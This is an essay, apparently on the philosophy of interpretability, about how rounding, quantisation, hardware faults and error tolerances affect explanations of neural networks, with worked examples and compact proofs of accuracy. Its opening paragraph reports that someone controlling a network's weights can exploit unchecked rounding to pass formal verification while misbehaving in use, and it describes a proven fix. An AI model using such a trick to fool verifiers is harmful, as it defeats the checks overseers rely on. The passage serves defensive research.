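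But the verifier's guarantees held up only because the rounding errors were small, which it never checked. Szász and colleagues, as well as Murray, also show that someone who controls the weights can exploit this to build a network that passes verification but misbehaves in use. Murray therefore adds a proven allowance for rounding to the lead the verifier requires. This removes few approvals on most of the networks tested.

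### Quantisation

As another remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest making the two functions agree. If every activation is a multiple of some step a and every weight a multiple of some step b, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of a·b. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact answer, as long as the accumulated rounding error is less than half of a·b. The hand-built exclusive-or network already has this property on binary inputs, because all its values are small whole numbers that BF16 can store exactly.

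Restricting values to a small set in this way is called quantisation. Engineers use it mostly to save memory, and when they do, it usually changes what the network computes. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights of 0.93 and −0.31, and the format allows multiples of 0.25. The weights are rounded to 1 and −0.25. On inputs of 1 and 3, the original unit computes 0.93 − 0.93 = 0 and stays inactive, but the quantised unit computes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and becomes active.

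Strictly speaking, rounding a model's weights to a lower-precision format creates a new computational graph, since a graph includes its weights. But the model's name, architecture and training history usually stay the same, so people still call it the same network. Other changes leave the weights alone, such as when a server cuts only the stored attention values to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues tested both kinds of change, and both made the output match the reference set-up less often.

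Quantisation matters for interpretability because researchers often study a full-precision model, while users may get a quantised one. A circuit that explains the original model's behaviour is at best a hypothesis about the quantised version until someone tests it there.

### Chips that make mistakes

A chip that rounds a number or replaces a tiny one with 0 is doing what its designers specified, but some chips also give results that nobody specified. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported that Google had found "mercurial" processor cores, which had slight manufacturing defects and seemed to work normally but occasionally returned wrong results without an error message. Google and Facebook (now Meta) both saw a few of them per several thousand machines. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* relays a story from Hochschild about a core that encrypted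 data wrongly, so that only the same core could decrypt it.

Engineers call this silent data corruption. The 2021 figures are counts of defective cores, so they don't measure how likely any particular result is to be wrong. They suggest that a company with enough chips will always have some defective ones in use.

A hardware fault can cause a far larger error than rounding. In BF16, the number 0.5 becomes about 0.504 if the last bit of its significand flips, but about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the first bit of its exponent flips.

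Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so there are many chances for data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated it affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

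Ma and colleagues also tested real faulty hardware. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 computers, or nodes, that had failed its tests, and they compared these with 15 healthy ones. After they fixed the order of every instruction, all the healthy nodes produced identical results, so any difference on the other nodes had to come from a fault. Three of the faulty nodes made no errors in the first experiment. On the worst one, nearly 3 per cent of the numbers output by the attention layers were wrong, while on several others it was fewer than one in a hundred million. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

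The errors in each training step were small, at most about 5 per cent of the gradient, the calculated direction in which training moves the weights. Over many steps, the models trained on faulty nodes performed about as well as the one trained on a healthy node but ended up with different weights. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, some faulty nodes also caused sudden jumps in the model's error, which in a few cases ruined the weights.

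Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, created faults by flipping random bits while training two small language models. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed performance at first but did the most damage by the end of training, while faults in most other places caused a larger disturbance that later faded. An engineer therefore can't judge a fault's importance from its immediate effect. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also report that some corruption behaves like harmless numerical noise, while some makes training stall or diverge.

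### Behaviour of the network or malfunction of the machine

Suppose a hardware fault makes a language model output the wrong word. The weights and prompt are the same as in a normal run, so it is unclear whether the network produced this word or the machine failed to run the network.

Saul Kripke discusses a similar problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). A physical machine always does what its parts make it do, even when a gear slips. Whether an action is a malfunction depends on the program the designer had in mind, not on anything in the machine itself. Google's encrypting core, for example, was consistent enough to undo its own errors, so its output was wrong only by the definition of the encryption method.

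Philosophers who write about miscomputation mostly accept a standard of this kind. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a system miscomputes when it fails to compute the function it is supposed to compute. Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero argue in *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015) that a program considered as a design can have unwanted effects, but that only physical things, such as the machine that runs a copy of it, can break down.

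On this view, the corrupted word is a malfunction of the machine. The fault explains why the word appeared, and we use the graph to determine which word should have appeared. But we can't use the ideal function as the standard, because rounding would then make nearly every calculation a malfunction. Ma and colleagues instead compared faulty nodes with healthy ones that ran the same program, which makes the executed function the standard. Rounding then counts as normal behaviour and a flipped bit as a malfunction.

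Hardware faults during training are different because the weights they alter, once saved, are the network's weights and part of its graph. A healthy chip that later runs those weights makes no mistake, even if the outputs are bad.

James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a mathematical proof can establish what a program does as an abstract object, but that whether a physical machine will behave the same way is an empirical question. Critics replied that he had misrepresented the purpose of verification, since its supporters knew that chips could fail. They may be right, but his distinction is useful here. Mathematicians can close the gap between the ideal function and correctly rounded arithmetic, as Murray did for one kind of network, but they can't prove that a given chip will round correctly. Engineers have to test the chip or repeat the calculation, as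 Xia and colleagues do for queries and keys.

### Levels of description

Marr's three levels, introduced earlier, suggest that an explanation can often ignore the hardware. His example in *Vision* (1982) was a cash register, which adds by representing numbers as digits and carrying from one column to the next, and can be made of metal wheels or transistors. The wheels don't help explain why the register adds. But Marr also thought that some phenomena, such as the afterimage from staring at a light bulb, are explained mainly at the physical level.

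Number formats belong to Marr's middle level, which includes how a system represents its data as well as the procedure it follows. Choosing between FP32 and BF16 is choosing a representation, like choosing between Arabic and Roman numerals. A defective core clearly belongs to the physical level. We could therefore accept Marr's reasons for ignoring hardware in most explanations and still have to mention the number format.

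Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person can have about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. The setting that turned the linear program into exclusive-or falls under structural transparency, since a person could find it in the software. Finding a fault that occurred only once takes run transparency. It requires values recorded during that run, because a trace calculated afterwards on a working machine would show only what should have happened.

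In 2026, researchers in AI safety proposed a formal definition of a substrate with four components:

- a language, meaning the programs and inputs that the system accepts
- a semantics map, which assigns a behaviour to each of them
- a resource profile, which covers time, memory and numerical precision
- an observable interface, meaning the part of the behaviour that someone can see

The four-line linear program illustrates all of these. Its language includes the equations and the input pairs. Its resources include whether subnormal numbers are available, and its behaviour is either a constant 0 or exclusive-or. An evaluator whose interface covers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) sees 0 for both and can't tell which function is running.

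The example also shows a weakness in the definition. It lists precision as a resource, but changing the precision changes the behaviour, so we can't specify the semantics map without first specifying the precision. The proposal also measures how similar two substrates are by how much their possible behaviours overlap, which depends on what counts as a behaviour. Two systems that choose the same tokens with different logits count as identical if behaviour means tokens, but as having nothing in common if it means logits. We can therefore use the definition to organise a comparison, but we have to choose what to explain before we can use it to decide whether the substrate matters.

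### Treating the substrate as noise

One could reply that all this is measurement noise. On this view, researchers are studying the ideal function. Rounding and faults scatter the results around it, and averaging over enough runs removes the scatter, as physicists do with a slightly unsteady instrument. Murray's normally trained classifiers support this view, as does the finding that most of a language model's token probabilities hardly change between runs.

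Averaging works only if the errors cancel, and rounding errors often don't. In the earlier BF16 example, the three orders of addition give an average of 258, but the exact sum is 260. Repeating the calculation in one fixed order gives the same wrong answer each time. Repetition on the same set-up also wouldn't remove the errors from underflow, which pushes every small value towards zero, or the position effect in LLaMA-2-7B, which comes mostly from one token.

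Researchers who want to treat the effects of number formats and hardware as noise need evidence that the resulting numerical errors are small or cancel out. They can often get this evidence easily, for example by rerunning a sample of inputs in FP32.

### When to cite the arithmetic or the machine

Woodward's account of explanation suggests changing the arithmetic or the machine, with the input and the graph held fixed, and checking whether what is being explained changes. If it does, the explanation has to cite what was changed; otherwise, the explanation can leave it out.

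| Explanandum | Change | Result | Cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linear program returns 1 on (0, 1) | Turn subnormal numbers on | It returns 0 | Yes |
| Attention in LLaMA-2-7B changes when a text shifts position | Replace BF16 with FP32 | The effect disappears | Yes |
| Greedy decoding picks one of two nearly tied tokens | Use a different batch size | It may pick the other | Yes, if it does |
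| The hand-built network returns 0 on (1, 1) | Replace FP32 with BF16 | It still returns 0 | No |
| An approved image in Murray's tests keeps its class at the usual distance | Replace exact arithmetic with FP32 | A search finds no exception | No |

Whether number formats and hardware belong in an explanation depends on how precisely we describe what we want to explain. The number format almost certainly makes no difference to why a model answered "Paris" when "Paris" had a probability of 0.99, but it probably does affect why the logit for "Paris" was 21.375 and not 21.5. Rios's proposal concerns logits, so it needs to include the arithmetic more often than an explanation of the model's answers would.

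The verdict also depends on which changes we consider. Even the hand-built network fails in a format that can't represent the number 2, but that doesn't mean every explanation of it must mention FP32. A reasonable range would be the formats and working machines people might actually use to run the network, plus exact arithmetic, which most analyses assume. Every network needs a chip to produce an output, but if any working chip would have given the same output, the particular chip doesn't help explain it.

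If we want to explain the weights themselves, we can't hold the graph fixed, but we can hold the training recipe fixed. Ma and colleagues did this by training identical models on healthy and faulty nodes, and the resulting weights differed. An explanation of why a model has these exact weights may therefore have to mention a defective chip used in training, even if that chip is no longer in use.

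## Completeness: coverage, accuracy and length

It is hard to say where an explanation of a network's weights should stop if it may have to mention a chip that failed during training. Under the model-plus-domain proposal, an input domain and a computational graph are enough for an explanation, so together they must be complete in some sense. But people use "complete" in several senses, and the domain and graph are complete in only some of them.

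### What "complete" can mean

An explanation may cover every input in its domain, give every step from input to output, name every factor that makes a difference, or leave nothing further to ask. A trace, a graph with its weights and a circuit diagram compare as follows:

| | Every input | Every step | Every factor that makes a difference | Nothing left to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | No, only one | Yes, as a list of values | No | No |
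| Graph with weights | Yes | Yes, once someone runs it | Only those inside the network, mixed with the rest | No |
| Circuit diagram | Only those on which the circuit matches the network | No | Yes, if the researchers found them all | No |

A trace includes every value but doesn't show what each value depends on, so readers can't use it to tell the hand-built exclusive-or network from the chain in which h2 takes input from h1. The graph shows these dependencies, but it represents the idle unit h3 the same way as h1 and h2.

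Researchers draw circuit diagrams to pick out the parts of a network that matter, so they leave other parts out on purpose. They may also leave out a part that matters, such as a backup component that takes over when an engineer disables the circuit.

Each of the three leaves questions open. Someone who has the weights can still ask why training produced them, and then why the training data had the patterns it did.

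### How much detail an explanation needs

Railton's 1981 article *Probability, Explanation, and Information* describes an explanation that would leave no question about an event unanswered, which he calls the ideal explanatory text. It contains the event's whole causal history, the mechanism behind every link, and the derivation of every law involved. Nobody could write such a text, and Railton didn't think scientists should try. He used it to define explanatory information, which is anything that reduces our uncertainty about what the text contains. "The model ran in BF16" is explanatory information, although it is a tiny fragment of the text.

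In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that adding detail improves an explanation only if the detail is relevant. They were replying to critics who had accused mechanists of believing that any added detail helps. Relevance depends on the contrast being explained, such as why the model answered "no" rather than "yes". The complete mechanism for a contrast contains all the factors relevant to it and nothing else. If two explanations are otherwise equal, the one with more of those factors is better.

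In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with a causal model that entails the event being explained, then removes parts or makes them less specific as long as the model still entails the event. If a 10-kilogram cannonball breaks a window, the explanation gives a range of masses instead of the exact mass. The model must also describe one kind of causal process, so "a cannonball or a loud noise" can't replace the cannonball. Strevens considers a detail that makes no difference a flaw in an explanation, even if it is true.

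The BF16 sum from earlier shows how the three positions apply to rounding. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives "yes" a logit of 256 instead of 260, so greedy decoding picks "no", which has 258.

| Account | What it would include about the rounding |
|---|---|
| Railton's ideal text | All four additions, the rule for ties, the transistors that applied it, why somebody chose BF16, and so on |
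| Craver and Kaplan, for "no" rather than "yes" | The number format and the order of addition, because changing either could have given "yes" |
| Strevens | Rounding lowered the sum by more than 2 |

Now suppose that the logit for "no" is only 200. Greedy decoding then picks "yes" whatever the order of addition, so Craver and Kaplan could leave rounding out of the explanation. Strevens's procedure still requires the premise that rounding lowered the sum by less than 60. Without it, the deduction applies only to the ideal function and not to what the machine printed. The premise is very weak, and any of the formats discussed earlier would satisfy it.

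Strevens's account requires only a limit on the rounding error, while the ideal text includes the error itself. Each logit in a language model depends on an enormous number of roundings, so only the limit is short enough for anyone to read.

### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2019 that understanding is closely tied to compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the idea, we understand a set of observations if we have a shorter description from which we can reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, we can replace a list of a pendulum's positions with an equation and a starting state. Purely random data has no regularities, so nobody can compress it or, on this view, understand it.

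But compression isn't enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. Neural networks are an even better example. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, which fix its outputs on about 10^4,814 inputs. The weights describe the model's behavior far more compactly than any zip file describes its contents, but having them wasn't enough to understand GPT-2.

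A zip file has to be unpacked before anyone can use what it contains. A table that gives the parity of every string of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 rows. The rule "answer 1 if the number of ones is odd" replaces the whole table, and a person can also see from it that changing any one digit changes the answer. A zipped copy of the table contains the same information, but to see this the person would have to unpack it and compare rows.

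"Short" is ambiguous too. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony (the number of entities an explanation mentions), conciseness (the number of bits needed to state it, given what the audience knows) and complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). The hand-built exclusive-or network and its rival are equally parsimonious, with two hidden units each. "It computes exclusive-or" is concise only for someone who knows the term. Millions of weights can have low complexity if a short program would reproduce them by generating its own data and training on it with a fixed seed.

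They also propose a score that weighs accuracy against length. It is the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, minus the explanation's complexity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises its score. If both terms are measured in bits, adding an exception that takes 20 bits to state raises the score only if it makes the data more than 2^20 (about a million) times as probable. The score therefore penalises patching an explanation each time it fails.

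### Proofs about networks that find the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the connection between understanding and proof length measurable. They wrote proofs that a network reaches a certain accuracy and examined whether knowing how it works allows a shorter proof.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. The main experiment used four numbers from 0 to 63, which allows 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Each model had one attention head and no layers of hidden units. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

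The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. On the input 5, 20, 21, 7, it puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so 21 gets the highest logit. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Average accuracy didn't fall when the team removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

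Each proof combines a calculation with a mathematical argument. The calculation takes a model's weights and returns a number b. The argument shows that, for any model with this architecture, b is no greater than that model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a model therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

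The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion.

A shorter proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Roughly, if the model outputs 63 for the inputs 5, 5, 63, 7 and 20, 20, 63, 7, it must also output 63 for 5, 20, 63, 7, because attention averages the contributions of the numbers. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call it cubic.

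Still shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the largest alike and assume the worst about them, instead of checking every combination of three numbers. They also find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add the results. The total can be far too pessimistic, because the worst cases may not be able to occur together.

A small example shows how understanding helps. Suppose the correct answer's lead is f + g. When a variable y is 1, f is 0 and g is either 9 or 11. When y is 2, f is 10 and g is either −1 or 1. The lead is never less than 9. But if we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 and −1, and can guarantee only −1. If we know that g depends mainly on y, we can split it into its average for each y (10 or 0) and a remainder of at most 1 either way. The sum of f and the average is always 10, and the remainder takes away at most 1, which gives the correct answer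 of 9. Gross and colleagues use this trick on the parts of the network that they know vary little in some respect. It doubled the guarantee at about the same cost:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003 per cent.

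The team also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to fill in by observation. Brute force leaves 2^30 values, which is 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14, and the shorter ones 2^12 or 2^13. So the shorter proofs do rely on more understanding of the network.

More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some proofs replace the attention scores with a single pattern, in which only the size of the attended number matters. In models where this pattern was more dominant, proofs of the same length tended to give higher guarantees. The relationship was clearest for one type of proof, where the pattern's dominance accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. A guarantee can therefore help assess an explanation, but a low one may mean either that the explanation is wrong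 or only that the proof's worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic.

The savings in computation grow with the size of the problem. For inputs of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average.

These results show a conflict between covering every input and being short. The average cubic proof leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unsettled, even though the model answers nearly all of them correctly. Only brute force covers every input, and it does so by running the graph over the whole domain, which is what the model-plus-domain proposal offers.

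### Errors that nobody can explain away

The attention scores in these models come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the final product with its main pattern introduces only a small error. Gross and colleagues tried to save more work by simplifying each matrix before multiplying, but they then had to assume that the errors from each matrix combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

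A simple sum shows why. If 100 errors are each 0.01 in size with random signs, their total is typically about 0.1 in size. Unless a proof can rule out all the signs agreeing, it must allow for a total of 1. The gap widens with more layers, because each layer can multiply the errors from the one before.

Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some facts about a network have no proof much shorter than running it. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would give up the guarantee. They also couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

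Later researchers have applied the method to networks that do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) and more general group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these studies also found that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. But researchers wrote all the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The paper suggests that crosscoders may help. A crosscoder describes a network's activations using one set of features shared by several layers, so a proof needn't translate between different sets from layer to layer. The work had not yet produced a formal proof of this kind.

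Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge compact proofs promising because they take many explanatory virtues into account. (Jaburi had contributed the text of one proof to the 2024 paper.) Their judgment seems fair for small networks. For large language models, the method's success depends mostly on keeping unexplained errors from accumulating, which nobody has shown is possible.

### Dmitry's Koan

In his online essay *Dmitry's Koan*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob argues that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision."

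Vaintrob illustrates this with two extremes, and thinks that neither should count as interpreting the model. The coarse extreme is an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from the previous two or three by counting how often each sequence occurs. It can barely write a sentence, but it accounts for most of the reduction in loss that a large language model achieves in training. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the token that comes next. Random guessing among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8. If an n-gram model has a loss of 4 and a large model a loss of 2, the n-gram model accounts for 6.8 of the 8.8 points of improvement, or 77 per cent. At the fine extreme, an explanation would have to include every accidental detail that training left in the weights.

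The fine end is unattractive partly because networks only approximate the functions we use to describe them. A ReLU network, for example, is made of straight pieces, so it can't compute a smooth curve exactly. Networks may also use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples. Each memorised example lowers the training loss a little, but a useful explanation shouldn't have to list them all. Measuring loss on new text excludes some of these, but not passages that appear in both the training and the test data, such as a piece of obscure fan fiction that appears a few dozen times online.

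Vaintrob proposes choosing a loss somewhat higher than the network's own and studying networks with nearby weights that have that loss. An algorithm that combines ordinary training steps with random noise can find them. It should tend to discard mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify and contribute little. Researchers could then repeat an experiment on the degraded network and see whether the result survives. He suggests using the gap in loss between the network and a much stronger one as a natural scale, but he isn't confident that loss is the best measure.

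There are good reasons for this doubt, because different measures of error can disagree. A common alternative is the KL divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is the network's probability for each token and q is the explanation's. It is 0 when the two agree completely. Here are three explanations of a choice between "yes" and "no", assuming in the last two rows that the error is split evenly between the two logits:

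| Explanation's error | Largest logit error | KL divergence | Same greedy token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both logits are 5 too high | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| "Yes" has 0.55 instead of 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.005 | Yes |
| "Yes" has 0.499 instead of 0.501 | 0.004 | 0.000008 | No |

Which explanation is most accurate depends on whether we want to explain logits, probabilities or text. The explanation with the least accurate logits gives exactly the right probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The explanation that gets the greedy token wrong has a KL divergence more than 600 times smaller than that of the explanation above it.

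The same score can also mean different things for different networks. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that a given KL divergence probably corresponds to much more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. If we destroyed 95 per cent of GPT-4's circuits, the rest might still predict most common tokens roughly correctly, while the same damage might change GPT-2's output a great deal. This is a conjecture, but it makes it risky to apply a small model's threshold to a large one.

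### A tolerance for logits

An explanation's tolerance is the largest error allowed in its predictions. Suppose an explanation predicts every logit to within e, and its highest predicted logit exceeds the second highest by more than 2e. The token with the highest predicted logit must then also have the highest actual logit, because its actual logit is at most e below the prediction, and every other token's actual logit is at most e above its prediction.

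| Predicted top two logits | Difference | With e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.4 and 20.9 | 0.5 | Settled, because 0.5 is more than 0.2 |
| 21.4 and 21.3 | 0.1 | Open, because the actual logits could be 21.3 and 21.4 |

In the open case, the explanation still narrows the answer to the tokens whose predicted logits are within 2e of the top one, but it can't determine which of them the model picks. For a longer text, it determines each token until the first near-tie, and after that someone has to follow each possible continuation separately.

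Greedy decoding depends on the gaps between logits. The error in a gap is at most 2e, and it can be smaller. For example, if an explanation makes all the logits too high by the same amount, the errors cancel and the gaps are exact.

For random sampling, an error of up to e in each logit can multiply or divide the odds of a token by at most exp(2e). With a tolerance of 0.1, a predicted probability of 0.5 for "yes" could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. If "yes" occupies the start of the sampler's interval, the explanation determines the answer whenever the random number falls outside that range, about nine times in ten.

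Rounding error adds to the explanation's error. If the explanation is within e of the ideal function, and the function the machine computes is within r of the ideal function, then the explanation is within e + r of what the machine computes. The explanation then determines the greedy token if the predicted gap exceeds 2(e + r). Rounding a logit between 16 and 32 to BF16 can move it by up to 0.0625. With e = 0.1, that alone raises the required gap from 0.2 to 0.325. Rounding in earlier steps may raise it further.

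### A fuller specification

A claim to have explained a network's behaviour should therefore specify more than a model and a domain:

- the explanandum, including whether it concerns logits, probabilities, tokens or accuracy
- the input domain
- the computational graph
- the arithmetic, meaning the number format and, where it matters, the order of operations
- the execution conditions, such as the chip, the batch and the sampler's seed
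- the tolerance and the way of measuring error

Let g(x) be what the explanation predicts for an input x, and r(x, c) what the network computes on x under execution conditions c, with the graph and arithmetic fixed. The explanation meets its specification if the error between g(x) and r(x, c) is no larger than the tolerance for every x in the domain and every permitted c. The model-plus-domain proposal is the special case in which the explanandum is the logits, the arithmetic is exact, the execution conditions don't matter and the tolerance is 0.

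Three examples show when the extra items matter:

| | Exclusive-or on (1, 1) | Largest of four numbers | Disputed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | The output is 0 | Accuracy over the whole domain | "No" rather than "yes" |
| Domain | (1, 1) | All 16,777,216 inputs, equally likely | One prompt, with everything the provider added to it |
| Graph | Three equations | The trained transformer | The exact version in use, quantised or not |
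| Arithmetic | Any format that stores small whole numbers exactly | Exact, with a separate allowance for rounding | BF16, with the provider's kernels |
| Execution conditions | A working machine | A working machine | Chip, batch, decoding settings |
| Tolerance | 0 | The gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy | Less than half the gap between the two logits |

For the single exclusive-or output, the new items are trivial, so the original proposal loses nothing by omitting them. For the whole-domain guarantee, the tolerance matters most. Without one, only brute force would qualify, which would rule out the shorter proofs by Gross and colleagues. The arithmetic also matters there, since they handle the difference between real and floating-point numbers in a separate part of the proof.

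Explaining the disputed answer requires every item. Suppose an insurer's model, under greedy decoding, answers "no" when a customer asks whether a policy covers some damage, but the insurer gets "yes" when it repeats the prompt. In the repeat, the logits are 21.375 for "yes" and 21.25 for "no". These are one BF16 step apart, so running the prompt in a different batch could easily have reversed their order. If the gap had been 3, rounding would be an unlikely cause, and the insurer should look for a different prompt, a different version of the weights or a faulty chip.

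If nobody recorded the batch, the insurer may never find out why the first run produced "no" rather than "yes". But it can change the explanandum and ask why the model scored the two answers almost equally, which it can answer from the graph and the prompt without any record of the batch. That may also be the better question for the customer, who has learned that the scores were so close.

Meeting the specification doesn't make something a good explanation. The exclusive-or network with the idle unit h3 meets it perfectly, and so would a table of all the outputs. The specification defines what an explanation has to get right, but choosing which parts are worth keeping requires an account like Strevens's.

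### Whether tolerance depends on the user

If people choose tolerances to suit their purposes, explanation can look like a matter of convenience. An engineer compressing a model may accept an error of 0.5 in each logit, while an auditor investigating a near-tie may need an error of no more than 0.01. The same circuit could then explain the behaviour for the engineer but not for the auditor.

People choose the question, but not whether an explanation answers it. If a circuit's largest error on the domain is 0.2, that is a fact about the circuit and the network. The engineer and the auditor can agree on the error but disagree about whether it is small enough. Length isn't subjective just because builders and watchmakers need different precision.

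The tolerance often follows from the network once we decide what to explain. If we want to explain which token greedy decoding picks, an error of less than half the gap between the network's top two logits can't change the result, and that gap is fixed by the network. A tolerance of 0 isn't neutral either, because it requires an exact match in every logit and so rules out nearly every explanation simpler than the computational graph.

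Still, the worry is partly right, because people can abuse a tolerance, as they can a domain. They can widen the tolerance after a test until the explanation passes. An explanation that predicts each logit to within 100 will almost never be wrong, but it will almost never be precise enough to answer a question about the network. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the tolerance before the test, or by reporting the error at several lengths, as Gross and colleagues do, so that readers can apply their own standard.

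Explanations that do well on different measures are harder to compare. If one circuit has the smaller KL divergence and another agrees with the network on more greedy tokens, the first explains the network's probabilities better and the second explains its greedy text better, but there may be no answer to which is better overall. A researcher who reports only one score has chosen which of the two to judge explanations by.
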